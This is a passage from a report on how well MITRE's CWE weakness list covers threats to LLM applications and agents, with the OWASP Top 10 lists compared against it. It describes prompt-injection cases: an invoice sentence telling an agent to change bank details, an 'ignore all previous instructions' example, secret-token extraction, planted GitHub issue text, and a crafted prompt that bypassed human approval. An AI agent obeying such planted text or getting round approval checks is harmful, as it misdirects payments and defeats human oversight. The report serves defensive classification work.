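# How well software weakness lists cover threats to LLM-based and multi-agent systems

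## What does a list of software weaknesses classify?

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the types of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable to attack. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs the list, and security companies, universities and government agencies help write it. Each entry has a number, a name and a definition, and usually includes examples and ways to find and avoid the mistake. CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 such weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

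Most entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) concern conventional code and circuits. Developers now also build products around large language models (LLMs), which generate text from a prompt, and connect several of these products to work on a task together. How many of these systems' problems CWE already covers depends on what kind of thing it lists, and "security problems" is too vague a description.

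### Attack, vulnerability and weakness

A flaw in LiteLLM, disclosed in April 2026, illustrates the distinction. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to LLM providers, using credentials it manages for the company. Each request carries a key, which LiteLLM checks against a database. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, the code for this check inserted the key directly into the text of a database query. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, a page in the US government's vulnerability database, someone without an account could send a specially crafted key, reach the query through the error-handling code, and read the database or perhaps change it. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reported that the security company Sysdig found attackers exploiting the flaw within days of its disclosure.

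Pasting a user's text into a query is dangerous because SQL, the language programs use to query databases, puts commands and data in one string and uses quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this mistake, gives the example of a program that lets users search their own items by name. If a user types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box, the first quotation mark ends the data early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everyone's items.

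Three catalogues have a record of SQL injection, and each record describes something different. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do. *CAPEC-66* describes SQL injection as a procedure. The attacker looks for places where an application accepts input, enters characters that have a special meaning in SQL to see whether the query breaks, uses the error messages to guess the query's structure, and refines the input until the database does something useful to the attacker.

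CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the register that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier. CVE-2026-42208 concerns one product and one range of versions, and a company that has upgraded can disregard it. Severity also belongs with the individual vulnerability, since it varies with the installation. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, point out that the practical impact depended on network exposure, database permissions and what the company had stored.

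CWE-89 covers any program that builds an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change the command. It isn't specific to LiteLLM, and the oldest item on MITRE's reading list for the entry is a magazine article from 1998. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, an anniversary report from September 2026, connects the difference between a weakness and a vulnerability to prevention. A team can prevent further vulnerabilities of this kind by changing how it writes its queries, whereas patching LiteLLM removes only one.

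MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness and harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Both definitions place the problem inside a component, and the second also assumes an attacker. They therefore fit poorly when a failure involves no attacker or arises between components that all work as designed.

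### How MITRE organises the entries

MITRE sorts weaknesses by how general they are, into four levels: Pillar, Class, Base and Variant. An entry is more detailed if it specifies more of these five dimensions: the behaviour (what the program does or fails to do), the resource the behaviour applies to, a security-relevant property of either, the technology, and the programming language.

CWE-134, Use of Externally-Controlled Format String, is a Base entry that specifies a behaviour (use), a resource (a format string, which is a template for printing text) and a property (someone outside the program controls the string). CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption, is a Class entry that covers any type of resource. CWE-467, Use of sizeof() on a Pointer Type, is a Variant because it applies only to languages that have pointer types.

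| Level | Dimensions it typically fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | One or two, very abstractly | CWE-682, Incorrect Calculation |
| Class | One or two | CWE-943, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Data Query Logic |
| Base | Two or three | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Variant | Three to five | CWE-564, SQL injection through Hibernate, a Java database library |

The counts are only a guide, so someone has to judge which level an entry belongs to. An entry with three dimensions could be a Base or a Variant, and MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* lists two dimensions for a Class, while the glossary lists one or two.

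A view is a selection of entries for one audience or subject. The Research Concepts view holds every weakness, in a deep tree under ten Pillars. The Software Development view holds about 400 that programmers commonly encounter. An entry can have different parents in different views. In Research Concepts, the parent of CWE-89 is CWE-943, which covers database queries of all kinds. In a smaller view for labelling published vulnerabilities, its parent is CWE-74, which covers all kinds of injection. MITRE also has a view for AI products.

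In many views, MITRE gathers entries under headings such as Data Neutralization Issues. MITRE called these headings "categories" until October 2026, when it renamed them "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with Classes. A Class describes a mistake, however generally, whereas a grouping only collects entries. MITRE forbids citing a grouping as the cause of a vulnerability. MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster* (2014), a heading over several pointer mistakes, carries this notice, for example. A heading that sounds like a particular threat is therefore no evidence that CWE covers the threat, and one has to look at the entries under it to find out.

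Many vulnerabilities need more than one mistake, and CWE has two forms for describing them. One is the chain, in which one weakness creates the conditions for the next. MITRE's *CWE-680*, Integer Overflow to Buffer Overflow, is a chain common enough to have its own number. A program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the variable and wraps round to a small number. The program then sets aside too little memory and writes data past the end of it.

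In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. An example is symlink following (CWE-61), where an attacker plants a link so that a program opens the wrong file. The attack requires a predictable file name, loose permissions and a race condition (a gap in time that the attacker can exploit), and fixing any one of them removes most of the risk.

In CWE, chains and composites come closest to describing how parts interact. But every part of a chain or composite is itself a weakness, so neither can express a failure in which each part behaves as its developer intended.

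### Where the list came from and who uses it

CWE grew out of CVE, which MITRE launched in 1999. MITRE's staff sorted incoming vulnerabilities under rough labels such as buffer overflow, directory traversal and information leak. *Being Explicit about Security Weaknesses* (Martin, Barnum and Christey, 2007) explains that these labels were good enough for running a register but too rough for comparing the code-scanning tools that companies were starting to sell. Buffer overflows, for example, have many variants, and a tool has to identify all of them. So MITRE went back to the records and compiled PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which arranged more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into about 290 types. The first public draft of CWE, released on 15 March 2006, merged PLOVER with two other taxonomies and thirteen further sources, and listed almost 500 weaknesses.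 MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020, according to its *History*.

Toolmakers use the list to state what their scanners can find, and buyers use it to compare those statements. Teachers use it to decide which programming mistakes to cover. Publishers of CVE records use it to label the causes of vulnerabilities, and those labels feed an annual ranking called the Top 25. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) recommends the ranking for both building and buying software.

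PLOVER grouped observed vulnerabilities into types, and a list built this way will probably lag behind new technology. If CWE has no entry for a threat to LLM-based systems, perhaps nobody has yet collected the cases and written one, and that gap will close with time and effort. But the threat may also be something that cannot be described as a weakness at all, in which case more work won't close the gap.

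### Root cause mapping

Root cause mapping means choosing the CWE entry that names the mistake behind a given vulnerability. This is difficult because vulnerability reports mostly describe other things. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* separates the language of weaknesses ("missing authentication") from that of impact ("gain privileges") and prerequisites ("unauthenticated remote attacker"). The LiteLLM record includes a prerequisite (the attacker needs no account), an impact (the attacker can read the database) and a weakness (the code mixed the caller's key into the query text). Only the last identifies the mistake, and it leads directly to CWE-89, the label GitHub supplied for the record.

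MITRE wants mappings at Base or Variant level whenever possible, because a more general entry gives a developer little to act on. A Class is acceptable if nothing lower is accurate. In the notes to CWE-89, MITRE also warns against the opposite error of forcing a vulnerability into a low-level entry just to follow this preference. People make both errors often enough to matter, and MITRE concedes that the industry does not yet map root causes accurately at scale. Each entry also carries a label that allows, discourages or prohibits its use for mapping. When no entry fits, MITRE advises treating this as a possible gap and proposing a new entry.

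### LLMs, agents and multi-agent systems

An LLM generates text from a prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The prompt usually contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the product has fetched, and the model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The developer gives the LLM a task and a list of tools, such as a search function or a mail client. The LLM writes a tool call, the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the prompt, and the LLM then chooses its next action. An error in the LLM's text can therefore cause a mistaken action.

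A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share memory or delegate tasks to one another. One agent's output becomes part of another's prompt.

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. A planner takes a request from the finance team, such as paying the invoices due this week, and divides it into steps. A worker carries out the steps, using tools to read a shared mailbox, query the supplier database and schedule bank transfers. A checker reads the worker's report and either releases each transfer or sends it back. The agents write to each other in plain English and share a file of notes, where the worker might record that a supplier has changed banks. Text written by people outside the company enters this invoice system every day through the invoices.

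The invoice system can go wrong in several different ways. If the worker's database tool pastes a supplier's name into an SQL query, the system has the same weakness LiteLLM had, and would have it even without an LLM. If an invoice contains a sentence telling the reader to change the supplier's bank details and the worker obeys, that is prompt injection, because the LLM has treated text the developer meant as data as if it were an instruction. The planner, the worker and the checker can also each do an acceptable job and still together pay the wrong account.

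### When a threat has a counterpart in CWE

The list has 956 entries, so a determined reader can find one that resembles almost any threat. To judge whether the resemblance is useful, the reader has to answer three questions.

1. Can one state the cause as a condition of the product, and not as an attack or a consequence?
2. Does an entry at Base or Variant level describe that condition?
3. Do that entry's detection methods and mitigations apply?

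A threat has a close counterpart if the answer to all three questions is yes, and a partial counterpart if the answer to only one or two is yes. It has no counterpart if no entry applies or if only a Pillar or a very general Class does, even when the threat's cause is easy to state.

The LiteLLM flaw easily passes this test because its cause is a condition of the code, which CWE-89, a Base entry, describes. Although LiteLLM is an AI product, its flaw closely resembles one from twenty years ago. To find such flaws, MITRE recommends automated analysis that traces how data flows through the source code. To prevent them, it advises developers to pass outside values to the database separately from the command. Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM fixed the flaw this way, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-391* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

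The question about causes is harder to answer than it looks for AI systems, because so much of the research on them describes attacks. In the notes to *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, MITRE says that it is still difficult to tell common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses. Writers can also get a yes by rewording an attack as a failure to prevent it. "The product does not prevent data theft" is phrased like a weakness, but it doesn't tell a developer what to look for or change. The question about detection and mitigation is meant to exclude such statements.

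The test is stricter than MITRE's own rule in one respect. MITRE accepts a Class as the root cause of a vulnerability when no Base or Variant is accurate. Here, a Class can earn at most a partial grade, and only if it is narrow enough for its advice to be usable. Deciding whether a Class is narrow enough takes judgement, so two careful people will sometimes grade the same threat differently.

The grades also do not measure how dangerous a threat is. SQL injection has a nearly exact counterpart, yet CISA gave federal agencies only three days to deal with the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM.

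## Which CWE entries are about AI?

The LiteLLM flaw fits an entry that covers any program with an SQL database. Far fewer entries are about AI itself. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a grouping from CWE 4.20 (April 2026), has four members. CWE-1039 covers inputs altered to fool a recognition system, CWE-1426 covers failure to check a generative model's output, CWE-1427 covers prompt injection, and CWE-1434 covers badly chosen model settings.

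All four entries concern the interface between a conventional program and a single model, covering the model's inputs, its outputs and how the developer has configured it. None covers poisoned training data, an agent's memory or messages between agents.

### Altered inputs (CWE-1039)

A product has CWE-1039 if it uses machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise complex inputs, such as images or sounds, and doesn't properly detect or handle inputs that someone has changed or constructed so that it misidentifies them.

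Suppose the company in the invoice example scans paper invoices, and its program runs `amount = read_total(scan)` followed by `schedule_transfer(amount)`. A dishonest supplier prints faint specks around a 1 so that the model reads a 7, although a person still sees a 1. The program has the weakness because it schedules the transfer without checking the amount the model read. Comparing the total with the purchase order would catch the change.

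MITRE lists CWE-1039 as a Class and the other three as Base entries. CWE-1039 doesn't specify the type of input or how the attacker altered it, so it covers both a doctored road sign and a distorted voice command. Under the grading used here, a threat that matches only this entry can get at most a partial grade. The entry also has little to do with LLMs that follow planted instructions, because an LLM that reads "change the bank details" and then changes them has recognised the words correctly.

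### Prompt injection (CWE-1427)

A product has the weakness in MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the LLM unable to tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. MITRE's example is a small program that asks a chatbot to compare two CWE entries. The user supplies two identifiers, and a line of Python puts them into the prompt:

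```python
prompt = "Explain the difference between {} and {}".format(arg1, arg2)
```

A user can add text after the second CWE identifier telling the chatbot to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots. This text becomes part of the prompt, and the chatbot adds pirate-style verse to its explanation. MITRE's fix is to reject any input that isn't "CWE-" followed by a number.

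This repair works because a valid identifier has an exact format. The free text in an invoice doesn't, and a harmful sentence there uses the same letters and punctuation as a harmless one. MITRE nevertheless rates it highly effective to clean user input and mark it as untrusted, and moderately effective to separate it from the developer's instructions within the prompt. The higher rating seems too generous for free text, since MITRE also writes in the entry that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious.

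MITRE also advises training the model to disregard malicious input and having a separate component, often called a guardrail, monitor the output. It recommends looking for the weakness by trying known attacks and reviewing the design. An LLM can respond differently to the same prompt, so testers should run each case several times and test again whenever the model changes.

### Prompt injection as command injection

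CWE-1427 is a child of CWE-77, Command Injection, in the Complete Weakness Hierarchy, the view that holds every weakness (called Research Concepts until MITRE renamed it in October 2026). CWE-77 is a Class covering programs that build a command partly from outside input, fail to neutralise the elements that could change the command, and send it to another component. By placing CWE-1427 under CWE-77, MITRE treats the prompt as the command and the LLM as the component that carries it out.

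CWE-1427 places the mistake in the product that assembles the prompt. A company can therefore have this weakness in its own code even if it uses another company's LLM, and it can't wait for the LLM's maker to fix the problem.

It also suggests a remedy, neutralisation, which suits SQL better than prompts. A developer can neutralise a quotation mark because SQL gives it a fixed meaning, but any sentence in an LLM's prompt might act as an instruction. Developers can strip out the special characters and tags that some attackers use, but not plain English. In a blog post about MITRE's work on AI weaknesses, Cisco says that AI systems generally don't keep control and data distinct, and that this makes their weaknesses harder to identify and fix.

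MITRE thinks AI researchers make too much of this distinction. It argues that most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, which may come from the design, code, configuration or data. This is a good reason to think that CWE can describe prompt injection. But describing it doesn't give developers a fix as dependable as the one for SQL injection, and most of the measures in CWE-1427 only make an attack less likely to succeed.

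The parent also affects statistics, because anyone who totals vulnerabilities by Class will count prompt injection together with attacks on operating-system commands. In July 2024, MITRE advised analysts to label most prompt injection attacks CWE-77, and CWE-1427 didn't appear until that November. One has to read a CWE-77 record from those months to find out whether it involves an LLM.

### What the mapping note excludes

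MITRE allows analysts to use CWE-1427 as the root cause of a vulnerability, provided that the product failed to neutralise input while generating a prompt. In its mapping note, MITRE lists three situations that might call for a different entry: the developer inadvertently put sensitive information into the prompt; the product generated prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, which can happen in indirect prompt injection; or a user jailbroke the model, getting it to ignore its own restrictions. MITRE doesn't name the entries to use instead.

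The rest of the entry doesn't follow these exclusions consistently. MITRE's second code example is a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its instructions. When a user asks it to repeat what it knows about the secret, it tells a joke and then reveals the token. MITRE first proposes adding instructions to refuse such requests, then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt. The second suggestion is clearly better, and it implies that the root cause was the sensitive information in the prompt, which is the first situation in the mapping note.

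Whether CWE-1427 covers indirect prompt injection is just as unclear. MITRE warns in the description that any outside source, such as Wikipedia, may contain malicious text, and the entry's references include a paper on indirect attacks. An analyst could argue for or against using CWE-1427 when an invoice contains a planted instruction. The case for it seems stronger, because the system has to read invoices from outside the company and the flaw is that it treats their text as instructions. Misplaced trust would better describe an agent following instructions from a website it had no reason to consult.

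### Unchecked output (CWE-1426)

MITRE's *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, applies when a product uses a generative AI component whose outputs it can't directly control and doesn't adequately check that those outputs comply with its security, content or privacy policy. The entry's parent is CWE-707, Improper Neutralization, which is a Pillar.

MITRE's real-world example is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned. This allowed cross-site scripting, in which a web page delivers an attacker's code to someone else's browser. The program that compares CWE entries prevents this with the line `resultHTML = encodeForHTML(result)`, which converts the chatbot's answer into harmless text before displaying it.

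Older entries already cover much of this. When MITRE published CWE-1426 in July 2024, it discouraged analysts from citing the entry as a root cause because it expected to revise the entry and feared that people would misapply it. It directed them instead to CWE-94, Code Injection, if the product passes a model's output directly to something that executes code, and to CWE-116, Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output, if the product should have encoded the output. By that advice, the missing `encodeForHTML` line is a case of CWE-116.

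The remaining cases are mostly outputs whose meaning is wrong. For example, the LLM in the worker agent might write the wrong account number, and the program might schedule a transfer without comparing the number with the supplier's record. Encoding the number would not help, because it contains no special characters. CWE-1426 seems most useful for mistakes like this.

MITRE recommends running the generative component without privileges, monitoring its output from outside, and training the model on good and bad examples. It also suggests "semantic comparators", which recognise differently worded items that mean much the same. Running without privileges is sound advice for a chatbot, but the worker in the invoice system needs permission to schedule transfers, so its developer has to rely more on checking the output. MITRE says developers may introduce the weakness by overestimating input filters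 and model alignment (training a model to behave as intended).

### Model settings (CWE-1434)

Generative models have settings that affect how they choose their output, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. MITRE's *CWE-1434*, Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters, covers products whose settings produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs. The entry's parents are CWE-440 (Expected Behavior Violation) and CWE-665 (Improper Initialization).

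In MITRE's example, a developer sets a coding assistant's temperature to 1.5 in its configuration file. The temperature can range from 0 to 2 and is normally 1. At 1.5, the assistant is much more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. Since a model may invent the same name repeatedly, an attacker can predict the name and publish a malicious package under it. Anyone who runs the assistant's code then downloads the attacker's package.

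MITRE's corrected file sets the temperature to 0.2, which lowers the risk without removing it. MITRE also recommends checking that each suggested package exists and comes from a trusted party. This check would protect users at any temperature, so omitting it may well be the more important mistake.

A reviewer can recognise the SQL injection in LiteLLM by reading the code, but can't tell from a temperature of 1.5 in a configuration file whether CWE-1434 is present. The error rate depends on the model and the task, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. MITRE says nobody can determine the best temperature in advance, so it advises testing different values, monitoring the results and documenting the settings. It rates such testing as only moderately effective at finding the weakness, because the possible outcomes are so varied.

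MITRE's description of CWE-1434 also mentions the learning rate and failure to converge, which concern training a model, although the entry is about settings for using one.

MITRE allows analysts to map vulnerabilities to CWE-1434 but gives its usual warning against forcing a match. When it published the entry in September 2025, it knew of no clear example among CVE records. It suggests that reports may describe the damage but omit the settings, or that outside researchers may be unable to see the settings. Another possibility is that settings are rarely the main cause of a vulnerability.

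### View 1448

In April 2026, MITRE collected its AI material in view 1448, Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products. The view has two groupings. One holds the four AI-specific entries, and MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* is the other. The view contained 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE, and 13 of the 17 were ordinary ones:

- **Text that another component might interpret as code or commands:** command injection (CWE-77), operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), code injection (CWE-94), eval injection (CWE-95), improper encoding of output (CWE-116) and template injection (CWE-1336).
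- **Files, stored data and web addresses:** path traversal (CWE-22), where crafted input leads a program to a file outside the permitted folder; dangerous file uploads (CWE-434); unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data; and server-side request forgery (CWE-918), where an attacker gets a server to fetch an address of the attacker's choosing.
- **Permissions:** unnecessary privileges (CWE-250) and missing authorization (CWE-862).

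MITRE says it includes so many ordinary weaknesses because much AI software is built from repositories of conventional software that uses AI components. Many public reports of AI vulnerabilities therefore involve common mistakes.

The general grouping also lists CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 a second time. This is odd, because MITRE defines the grouping as weaknesses that frequently appear in products without AI, and a product without a generative model can't have insecure model settings. SQL injection (CWE-89) was missing from the view in April, although MITRE had added an AI-related example to the entry in 2024 and attackers were exploiting a SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM the same month. The view is a useful reading list for developers, but a weakness it omits may still be relevant to AI.

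MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. People who write about LLM applications use the phrase for an agent that can do more than it should. CWE-250 describes the problem well if the worker in the invoice system can delete supplier records when it only needs to read them. It fits less well if the worker has exactly the permissions its task requires but schedules a large transfer without asking anyone. An alternate term helps people find an entry, but the entry may not cover everything they mean by the term. For example, MITRE lists "prompt injection" under CWE-1427 but notes that the term is attack-oriented and can involve other weaknesses too.

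In the view's "Research Gap" note, MITRE says that AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. It adds that its AI working group has discussed the subject many times, that research has focused mainly on attacks and on describing how AI systems are built, and that the few efforts to study weaknesses are at an early stage.

MITRE made much the same complaint in July 2024, in its notes to CWE-1426. It said that early research on a new technology seldom analyses root causes, and that there might not be enough detailed real cases to reveal patterns. It also suspected that many prompt injection vulnerabilities were ordinary injection flaws in which the dangerous text came from a model instead of directly from an attacker. The difficulty has slowed MITRE's work, but it still published two more AI weaknesses in the 21 months between the two sets of notes.

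### The AI entries, release by release

Organisations from the CWE and CVE communities set up the AI working group in 2024. Its purpose, according to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, is to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. CWE-1039 already existed, but most of CWE's other AI content was added after the group formed.

| Version | Date | Main AI content |
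|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | July 2024 | CWE-1426; an AI example in CWE-77; AI as a technology that entries can name |
| 4.16 | November 2024 | CWE-1427 |
| 4.17 | April 2025 | Major revision of CWE-1039 |
| 4.18 | September 2025 | CWE-1434 |
| 4.20 | April 2026 | View 1448 and its two groupings; no new weaknesses |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 16 new weaknesses, none of them filed as specific to AI |

Some entries have taken much longer to write than others. Members of the group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024, and chose to publish it quickly and expand it later. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and it appeared five months later. Lily Wong of MITRE submitted CWE-1434 a week after Rattray's proposal, but that entry took more than 14 months, with a subgroup meeting regularly from February to August 2025.

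AI accounts for half of the six weaknesses MITRE added to CWE from July 2024 to April 2026, a period when CWE as a whole was growing slowly. MITRE added one weakness in version 4.15 and one in 4.16, both about AI. It added three on other subjects in 4.17 and CWE-1434, which is about AI, in 4.18.

Version 5.0 broke this pattern. In its announcement, MITRE singled out a new hardware weakness, CWE-1461, which covers security-relevant differences between a design's behaviour in simulation and its synthesised implementation. The AI-specific grouping kept the same four members, so MITRE has not classed any of the 16 additions as unique to AI products, though some may still matter to them.

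View 1448 still has the same two groupings, but MITRE changed the membership of the general one in version 5.0, so the figures of 13 ordinary weaknesses and 17 in all describe the view as it stood in April. MITRE also revised the description of CWE-1039, the examples in CWE-1427 and the research notes in CWE-1426. In CWE-1434, it can now tie advice to model fine-tuning, a stage that conventional software doesn't have.

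## Which threats to LLM applications and agents match an existing weakness?

CWE has few entries about AI, but many threats to AI products have ordinary causes. Two lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on application security, give some idea of how many. OWASP (2026) published the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August, with items numbered LLM01 to LLM10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a companion list for agents, with items numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

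Twelve of the twenty items include at least one mistake with a close counterpart in CWE, five have only a partial counterpart, and three have none. These counts are rough because most items combine several mistakes and the lists overlap. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a guide from a company that sells AI testing tools, explains that a risk belongs on the LLM list while the model is a component inside an application, and on the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and downstream effects. Many real incidents are borderline cases under this division.

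### OWASP's cross-references to CWE

OWASP also links all ten risks in its LLM list to CWE in an appendix, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to 25 security and compliance frameworks. The project's leader, Guilherme Junior, writes in *GenAI Security Crosswalk* that each file shows which of a framework's controls address a given vulnerability. Compliance officers need that information, but it doesn't establish whether a CWE entry names the vulnerability's cause.

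Linking all ten risks to CWE overstates how much it covers if readers treat a link as coverage. For example, misinformation is one of the risks, but CWE has no entry for a person believing a false answer.

A single threat can easily be linked to several weaknesses. Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a page in an independent catalogue of AI threats, links prompt injection to six CWE entries. CWE-1427 and its parent, CWE-77, concern how a product builds a prompt. The other four (CWE-94, CWE-95, CWE-116 and CWE-1426) mostly concern what a program does with the model's output. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction to lie to its user has a prompt injection problem even if the program around it encodes every answer correctly. It therefore makes more sense to grade individual mistakes than whole items.

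### Model output that another program executes

Improper output handling (LLM10) matches existing weaknesses most closely. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the entry from the previous edition, says that users can control a model's output through the prompt, so passing that output to another component is similar to giving users indirect access to that component.

Suppose the invoice system displays the worker's reports on a web page. A supplier puts a script in an item's description, the LLM copies the description into its report, and the finance clerk's browser runs the script. This is cross-site scripting (CWE-79), and encoding the text prevents it, as on any other web page.

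Databases and shells (programs that run typed commands) work the same way. If the program pastes a supplier's name from the LLM into a fixed database query, the entry is CWE-89 and the remedy is to pass the name separately. If it pastes a file name into a shell command, the entry is CWE-78 and the remedy is to call the other program directly, with the file name as a separate argument. Each receiving program has a fixed grammar, so the remedy works regardless of who or what wrote the text. Scanners that trace data through code can also help once someone configures them to treat model output as untrusted.

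MITRE records a flaw in a ChatGPT interface as a chain, in which missing validation of the model's answers (CWE-1426) leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79). The developer can fix the cross-site scripting with much more confidence than the missing validation, because encoding the answers doesn't require deciding which ones look suspicious.

The match is weaker if the developer wants the LLM to write the whole command. For example, some products let a manager ask a question in English and have an LLM write the SQL query. The usual fix for CWE-89, keeping values separate from a fixed query, doesn't apply because there is no fixed query. The developer can still limit what any query can do, for instance with a database account that has read-only access to three tables.

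Coding agents raise the same difficulty for CWE-94, Code Injection. If nobody meant the model's text to run as code, unexpected code execution (ASI05) closely matches CWE-94, or the more specific CWE-95 when a program passes the text to a function such as Python's `eval`. But a coding agent is supposed to run the code it writes. If it deletes the wrong files, the more useful diagnosis is probably that the developer gave it too many privileges or didn't run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can reach.

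The 2026 edition of LLM10 also includes insecure code written by coding assistants. This needs no new CWE entry, because a function that pastes a user's text into an SQL query has CWE-89 (SQL injection) whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

### Model files and tool packages

Loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before anyone gives the model a prompt. Many model files, especially older ones, use Python's pickle format, which stores a series of steps for rebuilding objects in memory. In a malicious file, one of these steps can call a function that runs a shell command.

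CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data, is a Base entry for exactly this mistake. Developers can avoid it by using a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and labels but no executable steps, or by restricting the loader to a short list of safe object types. These fixes from ordinary software apply fully here, but they don't protect against a file whose numbers give the model a hidden harmful behaviour, which is a case of poisoning.

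The supply chain items (LLM04 and ASI04) also include software that an agent downloads while running. CWE-494, Download of Code Without Integrity Check, closely matches the case where the agent's program installs a tool package without checking where it came from or whether anyone has altered it. The program should verify the publisher's digital signature or compare the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with that of a trusted copy. Respan similarly says that documentation can describe where a model came from but can't guarantee it.

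These checks confirm that a package is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest or that everything the tool later delivers is safe. As an example of ASI04, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit involving GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, and the genuine server passed them to the agent. A signature check would have found nothing wrong, so the example is closer to prompt injection than to CWE-494.

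### Tools with too much access

OWASP describes excessive agency (LLM03) much more like a weakness than most of its other items. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as what allows damaging actions in response to unexpected or manipulated LLM output, whatever caused the malfunction. The trigger could be an invented fact, a planted instruction or another agent that an attacker controls. The developer doesn't have to predict the trigger and can check the product for three causes: excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

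Excessive functionality means a tool can do things its task doesn't require. The worker in the invoice system needs to read a mailbox, but its mail tool can also send messages. CWE-749, Exposed Dangerous Method or Function, is a close counterpart. A developer lists the functions the tool exposes, decides who needs each one, and removes or restricts the rest.

Excessive permissions are a problem with the account a tool uses. In OWASP's example, an extension meant to read one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can access everyone's. CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, closely matches this problem. Reviewers can find the mistake without running the LLM by comparing the account's permissions with what the task needs. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, recommends least privilege, a principle administrators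 have long applied to ordinary programs.

Excessive autonomy is harder to match to an existing weakness. OWASP's example is an extension that deletes documents without asking the user to confirm. CWE-356, Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions, is close, but it assumes that a person has started the action and needs a warning, whereas an agent may start the action itself. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* describes a principle that OWASP calls "least agency", under which agents get only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. CWE has no entry for violating that principle, so the grade is partial.

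The model must also be unable to bypass a confirmation step. In August 2026, Amazon disclosed that a crafted prompt could bypass human approval in one of its agent tools, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a collection of vulnerability records.

The same three causes explain much of tool misuse (ASI02), but an agent can also use a necessary tool, with suitable permissions, for the wrong purpose.

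### Missing authorization checks

A tool can give data to the wrong person even when its account has suitable permissions. Suppose suppliers can ask the invoice system about their own payments, and the worker has a tool, `get_payment(number)`, that returns any payment in the database. If a supplier asks about someone else's payment number, the LLM passes the number to the tool, which returns the payment. CWE-250 doesn't apply, because the account needs access to all payments, but the tool should have checked who was asking.

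CWE-639, Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key, is a Base entry that fits this case. It covers systems that let one user reach another's record by changing its identifier. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, also applies, but it can earn only a partial grade here because it's a Class. That seems harsh, as its advice is quite usable. Even if the LLM has been told to refuse such requests, the tool should take the supplier's identity from the login session, where the LLM can't alter it, and compare it with the owner of the record.

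Data leaks through document search match an existing weakness even more closely. Many LLM products turn documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and retrieve the documents whose vectors are closest to the vector for the user's question. If several customers share one index and the search ignores who owns each document, it can put one customer's contract into the prompt for another customer's question. CWE-612, Improper Authorization of Index Containing Sensitive Information, describes this mistake, though it doesn't mention vectors. The product needs to apply each document's access rules before retrieval.

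Other vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) don't match so well. For example, an attacker may be able to reconstruct text from its vector, and checking access to the original document won't prevent this if the vectors have leaked.

### Agents as deputies

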